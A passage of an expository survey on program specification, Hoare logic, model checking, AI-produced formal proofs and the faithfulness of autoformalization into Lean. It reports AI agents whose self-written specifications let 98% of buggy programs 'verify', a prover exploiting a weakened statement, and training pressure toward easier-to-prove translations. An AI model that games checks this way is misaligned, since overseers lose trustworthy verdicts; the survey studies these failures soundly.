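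A function that satisfies such a clause is a *fixed point*, because inserting it on the right side gives the same function back. Scott's semantics uses the *least* fixed point, which has a result only where the clause forces one. We can build it in stages. The first stage covers the states where the loop stops at once (x = 0), the second adds those where it stops after one pass (x = 2), the third adds x = 4, and so on. Together, the stages cover all even numbers from 0 up. They give no result for odd or negative numbers, for which the loop would never finish.

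This defines what every program in the language does, but no machine can always compute it. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

Widely used languages often lack an exact definition. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, point out that Python has a reference manual, but that in practice the language is defined by what CPython does, which is the program that runs almost all Python code. They had AI agents translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line, and test each translation against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. A second agent has accepted 4,071 of these functions, and 16% of CPython is now done. The work also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. The theorems are about the Lean translations,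 and the evidence that a translation matches the original comes from tests and review.

### What "returns the sorted list" means

Let a be the list that the function receives and b the list that it returns, with m elements. An obvious formal version of the claim is that b is in order:

> For all i and j, if i < j < m, then b[i] ≤ b[j].

The following function satisfies this specification:

```python
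def sort_list(a):
    return []
```

An empty list has no positions i and j to compare, so it is in order. We could also require b to be as long as a, but a function that returns the right number of zeros would pass. Requiring the two lists to contain the same values is still too weak, because it allows [1, 2, 2] as the sorted version of [2, 1, 1]. The missing condition is that b is a *permutation* of a, which means that each value occurs equally often in both:

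> For every v, the number of times v occurs in b equals the number of times v occurs in a.

For lists of numbers, exactly one b satisfies both conditions, so the specification is now complete. It may be incomplete for lists of records. If a program sorts employees by salary and two earn the same, either order satisfies both conditions, but the author may have wanted a particular one.

A machine can easily evaluate the two conditions for one input and one output. But the claim covers every possible input, so tests can refute it but cannot confirm it.

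A function that loops forever satisfies a specification that only restricts the lists it returns. Computer scientists call meeting such a specification *partial correctness*, while *total correctness* also requires the program to finish. A Python function can also finish but fail to return the list, for example if it ends with `return a.sort()`, because `a.sort()` sorts the list `a` but returns `None`.

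### Proving a program correct

In 1969 Tony Hoare published a set of rules for proving partial correctness without running the program. They use *triples* of the form {P} C {Q}, where P and Q are formulas. A triple is true if, whenever C starts in a state that satisfies P and finishes, the final state satisfies Q. There is again one rule for each construction, plus one that connects the triples to ordinary logic:

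| Command | Rule |
|---|---|
| x := t | {Q with t in place of x} x := t {Q} |
| C ; D | From {P} C {R} and {R} D {Q}, infer {P} C ; D {Q}. |
| if F then C else D | From {P ∧ F} C {Q} and {P ∧ ¬F} D {Q}, infer {P} if F then C else D {Q}. |
| while F do C | From {I ∧ F} C {I}, infer {I} while F do C {I ∧ ¬F}. |
| Any C | From "if P then P′", {P′} C {Q′} and "if Q′ then Q", infer {P} C {Q}. |

The formula I in the rule for loops is an *invariant*, a statement that remains true after each pass. Consider a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n:

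```
s := 0; i := 0;
while i < n do (i := i + 1; s := s + i)
```

If n is at least 0, the program should finish with 2s = n(n + 1). A suitable invariant is "2s = i(i + 1) and i ≤ n", and the proof has three parts:

1. The invariant holds before the loop, because s and i are both 0.
2. Each pass preserves it. The pass replaces i with i + 1 and s with s + i + 1. The new value of 2s is i(i + 1) + 2(i + 1), which equals (i + 1)(i + 2), as the invariant requires. Since i was less than n, i + 1 is at most n.
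3. When the loop stops, i is not less than n. The invariant says i ≤ n, so i = n and 2s = n(n + 1).

These few lines of algebra cover every n, just as induction covered every x in the proof of 0 + x = x. The loop also stops, because n − i gets smaller with each pass and never drops below 0.

The last rule in the table requires true implications such as "if P then P′", which Hoare's rules give no way to establish, so the algebra had to come from arithmetic. Stephen Cook made this dependence exact in 1978 with a theorem now known as *relative completeness*. It states that Hoare's rules prove every true triple under two conditions. First, a proof may use every true sentence of the language of P and Q as an axiom. Second, this language can describe, for every command C and formula Q, the states from which C either never finishes or finishes with Q true.

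The main difficulty in proving Cook's theorem is finding an invariant for each loop, and the second assumption provides one. This invariant, I, describes the states from which the loop either never finishes or finishes with Q true. If {P} while F do C {Q} is true, then P implies I. Each pass through the loop preserves I, and if the loop stops in a state where I holds, Q holds there too. The list of true sentences contains the implications that the proof needs.

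In arithmetic, the first assumption amounts to an oracle for Tarskian truth, which no program can provide. No other proof system can avoid the need for this oracle. The command x := x changes nothing, so for any sentence Q of arithmetic, the triple {0 = 0} x := x {Q} is true if and only if Q is true. A system that proved exactly the true triples would therefore prove exactly the true sentences of arithmetic.

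Choosing a decidable language for P and Q doesn't remove the problem. Presburger arithmetic is decidable, but it doesn't satisfy Cook's second assumption, because a loop can multiply two numbers by repeated addition and no Presburger formula can express the product.

In practice, an automatic solver replaces the oracle and tries to prove the implications. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) describes this approach in the language F\*. The solver works for simple cases, but it is easy to write a condition that makes it run for hours with no sign of whether it will stop.

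### Rice's theorem

Could some cleverer method decide whether a function sorts, without any proof? Henry Gordon Rice ruled this out in 1953. *Rice's theorem* states that no algorithm can decide any property of programs that depends only on their input-output behavior, apart from properties that all programs have or none do. The argument is short for sorting. Take any program p and write this function:

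```python
def g(a):
    p()
    return sorted(a)
```

Suppose a function g runs a program p and then sorts the list it was given. If p stops, g sorts every list, and if p runs forever, g never returns. An algorithm that could decide whether any given function sorts could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. The same construction works for any other property that some function has and a function that never returns lacks. If a function that never returns has the property, the argument applies to the property's negation.

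The theorem is about algorithms that answer correctly for *every* program, so a sound checker that sometimes abstains is still possible. It can accept a function when someone supplies a proof and reject it when a test fails. The theorem also doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as whether it contains a loop, or claims with a limit on running time. "The function returns [1, 2, 3] for the input [3, 1, 2] within a million steps" is decidable, because a machine can run the function for up to a million steps and check the result.

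The theorem doesn't apply to systems with a fixed, finite number of states. A machine can complete a recursion like Tarski's for these systems.

### Model checking

Consider a program that downloads files and tries again whenever a download fails. It has four states, and the arrows show which states can come next:

```
Idle   → Trying
Trying → Done, Failed
Failed → Trying
Done   → Idle
```

A language model might describe this program with two similar claims: "a completed download always remains possible" and "every attempt eventually leads to a completed download". *Computation tree logic* (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981, can express both. Besides the usual connectives, it has operators for what may or must happen later:

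- EF F: on some path from the current state, F holds now or later.
- AF F: on every path from the current state, F holds now or later.
- AG F: on every path from the current state, F holds now and always.

The first claim is AG EF done, and the second is AG (trying → AF done). The standard algorithm starts with the shortest subformulas and finds all the states in which each one holds:

| Subformula | States where it holds | How the algorithm finds them |
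|---|---|---|
| done | Done | Read off the system. |
| EF done | All four | Start with Done. Add every state with an arrow into the set: first Trying, then Idle and Failed. |
| AG EF done | All four | Start with the previous set. Remove every state with an arrow out of it. There are none. |
| trying | Trying | Read off the system. |
| AF done | Done | Start with Done. Add every state whose arrows all lead into the set. Trying doesn't qualify, because it also leads to Failed. |
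| trying → AF done | Idle, Failed, Done | Take the states where "trying" fails or "AF done" holds. |
| AG (trying → AF done) | None | Start with the previous set. Idle and Failed drop out because they lead to Trying, and then Done drops out because it leads to Idle. |

The first claim is true, but the second is false because the program can alternate between Trying and Failed forever. Like the semantics of loops, these calculations build fixed points in stages, but with four states they must stop after at most four rounds.

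The running time is proportional to the number of subformulas times the total number of states and arrows. The example has seven subformulas, four states and five arrows, so the algorithm needs on the order of 7 × 9 = 63 steps. This running time grows far more slowly than the n^k combinations that k nested quantifiers can require over a table with n objects. One set of states per subformula is enough because a CTL formula is always about a single current state.

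The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. A program with ten 32-bit variables can have 2^320 states. Methods that represent large sets of states compactly help with some systems, but for most software the practical options are to check a simplified model of the program or to prove the claim.

### From seL4 to 123 libraries

Such proofs used to require years of expert work. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel from 2009. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps applications apart. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The engineers spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and implementing the kernel, according to a retrospective that Langley cites.

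The seL4 proofs show that the kernel's code does what a detailed specification requires, and further proofs concern security. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, announced a security proof for AArch64 processors. It shows that the kernel keeps applications from learning information without authorization. All these proofs depend on a published list of assumptions.

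Two months later, Anthropic and the company Theorem released proofs about far more code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project turned 239 of these tests into theorems that the test program exits normally on *any* input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could run the test on all of them.

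The kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives their total length as about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The work took a few weeks and uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude patched bugs along the way, and a proof about patched code does not protect anyone still running the old version.

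The theorems are about a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor and a fixed amount of memory. The model also includes Linux's behavior. The proofs cover only programs that run as a single thread with all of their libraries built in, and they do not cover faulty hardware.

The difference between a few weeks and 20 person-years is large, but the two projects proved different things. "Does not crash" is a much weaker specification than seL4's, and it has the same weakness as "the output is in order". A library that returned an empty result for every input would satisfy "does not crash", unless an assertion in the test happened to fail. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about the faults that such a specification leaves out, in which software breaks implicit rules for how it should work but rarely fails in ways that automated tools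 detect.

Stronger specifications are possible for existing code too. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression method conforms to the published standard. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of the unmodified library behind the messaging app Signal, including forward secrecy, which means that stealing a user's current keys does not reveal earlier messages. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which Lean's kernel checked. The result still depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that no proof covers, and an agent wrote the specifications with human guidance.

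Both Chaudhuri and colleagues and the Anthropic project worked with machine code, so their results do not depend on a correct compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for verifying a program for x86 processors in its compiled form. Proofs about source code require trust in more components. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program verified in Lean. The tests revealed no memory errors in the program itself, but they revealed two bugs that the proofs did not cover, one of them in the runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

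### When an agent writes the specification

Few programmers write formal specifications, so an AI agent may have to produce the specification, a formal version of the program and the proof. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, tested how reliable this is on 206 short Python programs, half correct and half with a known bug. An agent that did the whole task in one go with a program verifier "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. The verifier is designed to accept only valid proofs, so the problem was in what the agent had given it to prove.

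Lahiri's remedy is to split the task into stages. The agent translates the program without knowing what it must prove, and automatic checks keep it from changing the translation later. With Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and a second tool that searches for counterexamples, this method gave a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 92% of its verdicts were correct. A language model that judged every program directly was right 72% of the time, but the staged method was more reliable partly because it could abstain.

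A verdict of "buggy" required a proof that the program violates its specification on some input. Failing to prove the program correct was not enough. One of Lahiri's examples is a function that should add 1 to each number in a list and return the average. A buggy version adds 1 only once, to the total. For the list [0, 0], it returns 1/2 instead of 1, and Dafny can confirm this.

Most of the wrong verdicts came from incorrect *preconditions*, the assumptions about which inputs a program has to handle. Small differences in wording matter, as an example in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) shows. The documentation of a Java method that inserts an element into a list might contain the condition "if the index is valid". A language model can plausibly formalize this as "at least 0 and less than the size of the list", which is right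 for reading an element but excludes inserting one at the end.

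## Translating English claims into a formal language

*Autoformalization* is the machine translation of natural-language statements into a formal language. Evaluators, proof kernels and program verifiers all work on formal sentences, so a claim written in English must be translated before they can check it. A formal statement is *faithful* if it expresses what the author of the source sentence meant, and a *misformalization* if it doesn't. A proof kernel accepts a valid proof of a misformalization because the English sentence is not part of its input.

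### Why the link to English is an empirical claim

Suppose a language model writes an English sentence, a translator turns it into a formula, and a checker finds that the formula is true. The reader wants to rely on the English sentence, and this takes a further premise. For the earlier claim about stamps, the premise is a T-sentence with English on the left:

> "3-cent and 5-cent stamps can make up any postage of 8 cents or more" is true if and only if for every n ≥ 8 there are natural numbers a and b with 3a + 5b = n.

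The T-sentence of every formula of arithmetic follows from Tarski's clauses, but this one doesn't, because they have no clause for "stamps" or "can make up". It is a claim about how people use English, and it assumes, for example, that nobody cuts a stamp in half. Almost everyone would accept it, but the evidence comes from knowing the language and the situation, and that evidence may be weak for a harder sentence.

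Tarski's test presupposes translation, because the right side of a T-sentence must be the sentence named on the left or a translation of it. For arithmetic this requires no work, since whoever sets up the language stipulates that + stands for addition. But a sentence already written in English has a meaning, so nobody can stipulate one for it.

Equivalence alone is a poor test of whether a formal sentence translates an English one. "If and only if" requires only that both sides have the same truth value, so "snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green. Anyone who already knows that two sentences are true can confirm that they are equivalent in this sense without learning whether one translates the other. But someone who uses a checker doesn't yet know whether the English sentence is true, so they can establish the equivalence only from the meanings of the two sentences.

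### Three versions of one theorem

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) illustrates the problem with the extreme value theorem: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints.) The paper gives three Lean versions, all of which compile. In each, K is a compact set of real numbers and f is continuous on K.

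| Version | Extra assumption | Conclusion | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | K is not empty | There is an x in K such that for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | Yes |
| B | None | There is an x in K such that for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | No |
| C | K is not empty | For every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) | Yes |

Version A is faithful. Version B fails when K is empty, because there is no x to choose. A checker that also looks for disproofs could find this case and report that a famous theorem is false.

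Version C swaps the quantifiers. It is trivially true, even if f is not continuous, because one can always choose x = y. A prover can finish the proof in a line or two, and the kernel will rightly accept it. A user who sees only the English sentence and the verdict would think the system had proved the extreme value theorem.

The English sentence omits the condition that K is nonempty, so version B is the more literal translation. Mathematicians supply the missing condition without noticing. A translator that follows the wording exactly will sometimes be wrong, and one that adds conditions has to guess which ones the author assumed.

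### Where the mistakes come from

The best record of such mistakes comes from an open collection of research problems in Lean, hosted by Google DeepMind. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures. Contributors have found and corrected 291 misformalizations, which the paper sorts into three levels. At the *translation* level, the source is accurate and explicit, but the person or program writing the Lean version made a mistake. At the *underspecified* level, the source is accurate but leaves something out. At the *source* level, the informal text doesn't say what its author intended.

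| Level | Type | Corrected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | A misplaced bracket compared each term of a sequence with infinity, instead of the sequence's upper limit. |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" included the infinitely many zeros that Lean assigns above a polynomial's degree, so no polynomial qualified. |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | The statement fixed the set of vertices in advance, when it should have said that some set of vertices and some graph on it exist. |
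| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | 23 | The Lean version covered every N from 1 upward, but the source meant all sufficiently large N. |
| Source | Reporting | 15 | "At most countably infinite" turned into "countably infinite" in a later text. |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 | Erdős Problem 728, below. |

About 87% of the corrections fix translation errors, which better translators could avoid. The other 39 are harder to avoid, because even a perfect translation of the text would have been wrong. The table also counts only mistakes that somebody noticed, and a missing bracket may be easier to notice than an unstated convention.

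Three problems posed by Paul Erdős show how hard it can be to say what the intended statement is. Problem 978 is whether, for a polynomial f of degree k, infinitely many of the values f(n) are free of (k − 2)th powers, meaning that p^(k − 2) does not divide f(n) for any prime p. If one such prime power divides every value of f, the answer is trivially no. Several attempts to formalize the question led to a new informal version, which excludes this case and also requires that k be greater than 3 and not a power of two.

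Erdős Problem 728 concerns how large the gap k = a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × k!, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. If b = n, then k = a and the two products are equal, so the gap can be as large as one likes. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, explains that a further condition can exclude such easy solutions, for example that a and b are both at most (1 − ε)n for some ε > 0. Somebody had to decide whether the problem included such a condition. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and the formal prover Aristotle found infinitely many solutions under this bound on a and b, with a gap close to any chosen multiple of log n. Sothanaphan calls it the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own.

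There are two accounts of Aristotle's proof of Problem 124. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Aristotle exploited a formulation weaker than the one Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed the weakness until Aristotle found a trivial proof. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement contained an extra hypothesis by mistake, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Both accounts can be right. A proof that doesn't use a hypothesis also proves the statement without it, so the mistake in the Lean file didn't affect the proof's validity for the corrected statement. That statement may still be easier than the question Erdős intended.

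### How common they are

In their audit of Lean benchmarks, published in June 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five widely used problem collections in 13 released versions, about 10,300 statements in all. Their programs produced 4,833 findings, which are not all separate errors, because most are only warnings and the same fault can appear several times where many versions are copies of the same benchmark.

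A typical warning concerns division or subtraction, which Lean defines even where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined or needs negative numbers. In Lean, 2/0 is 0, and so is 2 − 3 for natural numbers. "For every natural number n, (n − 1) + 1 = n" therefore looks true but is false at n = 0, where the left side is 1. The programs flag a division unless they can prove that the divisor isn't zero, and a natural-number subtraction unless they can prove that the ordinary result isn't negative. Often the flagged operation does meet the condition, but the program couldn't prove it.

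About 400 of the findings come with a certificate that Lean can check, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem or a proof that its hypotheses contradict each other. Half of these are the unsound axioms in ProverBench, which are faults in how the files were put together and provide little evidence about translation. In 79 cases the programs found specific values that refute the statement.

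Contradictory hypotheses are an especially easy error to miss, since any conclusion follows from them. An earlier version of one CombiBench problem was meant to say that N is the smallest period of a word, so it stated that no number below N is a period. But Lean's definition counted 0 as a period of every word, so the hypotheses could never all hold, and any conclusion was easy to prove.

Misformalizations distort benchmark scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified faults, on which two provers had scored zero because the statements were unprovable. After the researchers corrected the statements by hand, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Weakened statements inflate scores, and success rates fell when the researchers tested provers on a repaired version of the ProofNet benchmark.

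Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, examined a benchmark of 488 competition problems. They found that the English and Lean statements didn't match for more than half of the problems, and they corrected over 300 Lean statements. They also ran a translator followed by a prover, and gave credit only when the finished proof matched the original English problem. The published accuracies of about 97% for the best translator and 71% for the prover would suggest a combined score of about 69%, but the actual score was about 35%.

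Translation may be much less accurate for formal languages with less training material. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which only 25 to 34% of translations into a language for planning problems were semantically correct.

Careful human review reduces the rate of unfaithful translations but does not eliminate them. *Formal Conjectures* reports that its maintainers audited a fixed set of 100 solved problems and supporting statements after releasing it, and found 14 unfaithful statements. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker statements could make a proof look more impressive than it is. The maintainers treat 14% as a lower bound on the error rate.

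### Back-translation and model judges

An easy way to test a translation is to reverse it. One model translates the formal statement back into English without seeing the source, and another compares the result with the original sentence. Another option is to ask a model directly whether the formal statement is faithful to the original.

Both methods catch many errors but are much less reliable than their scores suggest. Ospanov and colleagues tested a translator called Herald, with up to 128 attempts per problem. A back-translation pipeline rated Herald as successful on 97.5% of the test problems, while human experts rated it as successful on 62.7%. For another translator, Kimina, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%.

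With only one attempt per problem, the model accepted fewer of Kimina's translations than human judges did (58.6% against 88.1%). A likely explanation is selection. A judge that makes random mistakes is too harsh on some translations and too lenient on others, but a translator with 128 attempts needs only one lenient verdict to pass. Any system that generates candidates until a judge accepts one will have this problem.

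Ammanamanchi and colleagues had two models check 92 problems with known faults for six types of error. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so it could help human reviewers decide where to look but couldn't replace them. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

Back-translation also has a weakness that better models won't necessarily remove. The English description of a formal statement can be as vague as the source, and then the two match perfectly even if the formal statement is wrong. Liu and colleagues give an example for the Java method that inserts an element into a list. One candidate translation crashes when the inserted element is null, Java's marker for a missing object, because it tests equality incorrectly. The model wrote that the element at the given index "equals the inserted element", which matches the source,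 so the candidate got a perfect score.

Their own system, Monty, compares the two texts clause by clause and also runs the candidate on automatically generated tests. If two plausible candidates remain, it finds an input on which they differ and asks the programmer what should happen. On one set of Java assertions, this raised the share of correct answers among those returned by a small model from 75% to about 92%. The question to the programmer matters most here, because it brings in new information about what the author meant. (In the experiments, a program that knew the right answer played the programmer.)

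### Agreement among several translations

Another approach is to translate the sentence several times and accept the result only if a solver can prove the translations equivalent. Bayless and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, do this for statements that must comply with a written policy. They report soundness above 99%, by which they mean a measured rate rather than a guarantee. To achieve this, the system abstains when translations disagree.

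Comparing several translations of the same claim catches most random slips. If each of three translations is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three are wrong in one case in a thousand, and the error goes unnoticed only if they are all wrong in the same way. But translations by similar models are not independent. If the source leaves out the condition that K is not empty, every translator may leave it out too, and they will all agree on version B.

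Ambiguous sentences cause the same problem. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read a book, possibly a different one, or that they all read the same book. If all the translators choose the first reading out of habit, their agreement isn't evidence that the author intended it.

### Probing the consequences

Mohammad and Sheikh propose to test a formal statement by what follows from it, in a method they call Bidirectional Provability Fingerprinting:

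1. A model reads the English sentence and writes *probes*, which are related statements. It predicts which of them should follow from the sentence, and which should imply it.
2. A translator turns the probes into Lean.
3. Lean tries for up to 30 seconds per probe to prove the corresponding implications for the candidate translation.
4. The more the results differ from the predictions, the lower the candidate's score.

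The statement "every compact set has an element" is a good probe for version B of the extreme value theorem. Version B implies it, but the real theorem shouldn't, since the empty set is compact.

The researchers tested this on roughly 2,100 pairs of English and Lean statements, many of which they had altered by fixed rules, such as swapping quantifiers or dropping a hypothesis. The method detected 89.6% of the altered statements and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful ones. At the same rate of false alarms, a model judge detected 63.3% and back-translation 58.9%. The comparison favors the new method somewhat, because it generates its probes by making the same kinds of alterations. A second test used 384 translations that a model had produced. The method's agreement with expert labels was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A model judge's agreement with the labels was 0.58,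 and two experts agreed with each other at 0.81.

These are good results for a workshop paper, but the underlying idea has the same logical problem as the snow and grass example. Mohammad and Sheikh count a translation as faithful if it is provably equivalent, given Lean's library, to the formalizations that competent mathematicians would accept. Versions A and C are both theorems, so each can be proved from the other by proving it outright and ignoring the assumption. By this definition, version C is a faithful translation of the extreme value theorem.

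In practice the method can still separate A from C, because 30 seconds is often too short to prove a probe from scratch, so it depends on the prover being weak. The researchers expect stronger provers to remove most of the remaining errors. This is plausible for false alarms caused by unfinished proofs, but a stronger prover would make true but trivial translations like version C harder to detect.

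Mohammad and Sheikh also misclassify one of their own examples. The source sentence is "Every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective", and the candidate replaced "group" with "monoid", a similar structure whose elements need not have inverses. The method accepted the candidate, but a separate test, which compares the structures named in the Lean statement with those the English sentence requires, flagged the change. They class it as a difference in convention, which by their definition no probe can detect. But the monoid version is false. The map that sends each pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b is a homomorphism under addition, and its kernel is trivial because only (0, 0) goes to 0. It is not injective, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both go to 1. A probe with this example would have exposed the mistake, but none of the generated probes contained it.

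### Readings from a hand-built grammar

All of these methods rely on language models to interpret the English sentence. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, use a grammar instead. Linguists wrote the English Resource Grammar by hand over many years, and it gives the same analysis of a sentence every time. The system, published in November 2026, checks a model's translation into first-order logic as follows:

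1. The grammar parses the sentence and returns a separate analysis for each way of attaching its parts. In "every student saw a teacher with a telescope", either the teacher has the telescope or the students looked through it.
2. Each analysis leaves the order of the quantifiers open, and a second program lists every permitted order.
3. Fixed rules convert each result into a formula.
4. A solver checks whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to any of these.

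For "every student read a book", the formulas are:

> ∀y (Student(y) → ∃x (Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x)))
>
> ∃x (Book(x) ∧ ∀y (Student(y) → Read(y, x)))

This is a *scope ambiguity*, because the two readings differ only in which quantifier contains the other. The system accepts either formula. It rejects a translation only after comparing it with every reading its rules can convert, and abstains if the search is incomplete.

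The solver lets words such as "student" and "read" stand for anything, so it counts two formulas as equivalent only if they have the same truth value under every interpretation. Unlike the probing method, it therefore doesn't treat two statements as equivalent just because both are true.

Clark and Katz took correct translations and changed one thing in each, such as the direction of an implication. The system rejected all 48,839 altered formulas from two older benchmarks. They also built a harder benchmark of 2,000 longer sentences, half of them paired with faulty formulas, and the system classified every pair correctly. The best model judge was right 74% of the time and accepted about half of the faulty formulas. But the judges were small models from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would compare.

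The cost is coverage. In a further test, the system answered a reasoning question only if it could certify the translation of every premise and of the question itself. All its answers were correct, but it answered few questions on some benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Answered | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 20,058 | 25.5% | 74.5% |
| RuleTaker | 19,021 | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| PrOntoQA | 9,000 | 56.7% | 43.3% |

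The English in these benchmarks is also far simpler than what language models normally write. Programs generated much of it from templates, producing sentences like "If something is rough and blue then it is warm". With help from a language model, Clark and Katz wrote separate conversion rules for each style of benchmark because the benchmarks follow different conventions. For example, RuleTaker treats "the cat" as a name. So part of the near-perfect agreement comes from fitting the rules to the answers' format. The default rules exclude unrestricted relative clauses, most pronouns, words like "might", and quantifiers such as "most".

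The remaining errors show a limit that would apply to any grammar. The system accepted 52 model-written translations that disagreed with the benchmarks, and in every case the grammar allowed the reading. Forty-two of these translate sentences of the form "As are not Bs" as "not all As are Bs", while English speakers normally mean that no A is a B. A certificate from the system establishes that the formula is one grammatical reading of the sentence, but the grammar cannot determine which reading the author intended.

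### Fixing the statement before the proof

The most successful remedy so far is to agree on the formal statement before anyone has proved it. *Formal Conjectures* does this for open problems. Contributors, most of whom now use AI tools, write the Lean version, and people who know both Lean and the subject review it. Each new definition should come with small test theorems that must hold if the definition is right. These tests and other supporting facts about definitions make up 36% of the collection. Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof and other systems then regularly try to prove and disprove the statements. A surprisingly easy proof usually means the statement was misformalized.

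Anyone who later claims to have solved the problem has to prove the statement already in the collection, not a more convenient one. In 2026, formal proofs of such statements confirmed two results that mathematicians had announced: a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, and a solution of the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere. OpenAI also formally proved the existing statement for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and changed only technical details such as notation and imports.

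Experts still have work to do after a proof is complete. A proof checker verified OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists in four dimensions. The checker's kernel cannot determine whether a formal definition captures what physicists mean by such a theory. A committee of five outside experts examined and accepted the proof in November 2026. According to Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the committee also found that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit, which a formal check cannot detect either.

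This remedy suits well-known conjectures, each of which is worth a few hours of an expert's time. It is much less useful for the ordinary output of a language model, which consists mostly of sentences that nobody has written before. The formal statement of such a sentence is written after the model makes the claim, often by the same model.

### Low error rates and certification

One view is that translation errors will soon be too rare to matter. Most corrections in *Formal Conjectures* concern mistakes that a more careful translator would avoid, and models have become much better at Lean since the 2025 studies. Less translation also needs checking than it seems, because people need to read only the final statement and the definitions it depends on. In a formal proof with thousands of intermediate theorems, misformalizing one of them usually does no harm, because the kernel accepts the final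 theorem only if the steps support it.

The other view is that nobody can certify a translation without a standard of meaning that is independent of the translator. An error rate measures disagreement with some standard, which at present is human judgment. Experts disagree too, and Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48% of the sentences in existing datasets had more than one legitimate reading. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one translation in a thousand is wrong, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 translations and find no mistakes, and the result would hold only for sentences like those in the sample. Training a model to produce accepted proofs can also push its translations toward statements that are easier to prove, so an average error rate measured before that training may no longer apply.

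The second view is right about what "certify" means, but it sets a stricter standard than most users need. People rely on human translators, and on their own reading, without any certificate. If errors become rare enough, a checker that combines a good translator with a kernel will be very useful, even though its verdicts on English sentences will be only probably correct and it won't be sound in the strict sense. Using a grammar wouldn't make it sound, because the grammar's rules are themselves a theory of how people use English. But those rules are fixed and public, so correcting a faulty rule corrects the translation of every sentence that uses it.

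One way to restore the guarantee is for the author to adopt the formal statement as the official claim and treat the English as commentary on it. The T-sentence for the claim then follows from the clauses, as it does for any other formula. Mathematicians can already cite a conjecture by the exact version of its Lean file, and programmers can make a formal specification part of a contract. This works when the author is available and can read the formal statement well enough to know what they are agreeing to.

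## Why English does not meet the conditions of the recursion

The methods in the previous section all translate an English claim into a formal language before checking it. A more direct approach would be to write Tarski-style clauses for English itself. These clauses would still be an empirical theory of how people use English, but researchers could test one finite list instead of judging every translation separately. Donald Davidson and Richard Montague both tried this in the 1960s and got quite far.

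### A truth theory for English

Davidson, an American philosopher, set out his project in *Truth and Meaning* (1967), starting from the fact that people understand sentences they have never met. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he reasoned that nobody could learn a language unless the meaning of every sentence came from a finite vocabulary through a finite number of operations. In *On Saying That* (1968), he therefore asked for a theory with finitely many words and devices that yields a correct T-sentence for every sentence of the language.

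Davidson wanted to explain meaning through truth, so he could not assume, as Tarski did, that we already know which sentences translate each other. He required only that the T-sentences be true. This seems to allow a theory on which the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green.

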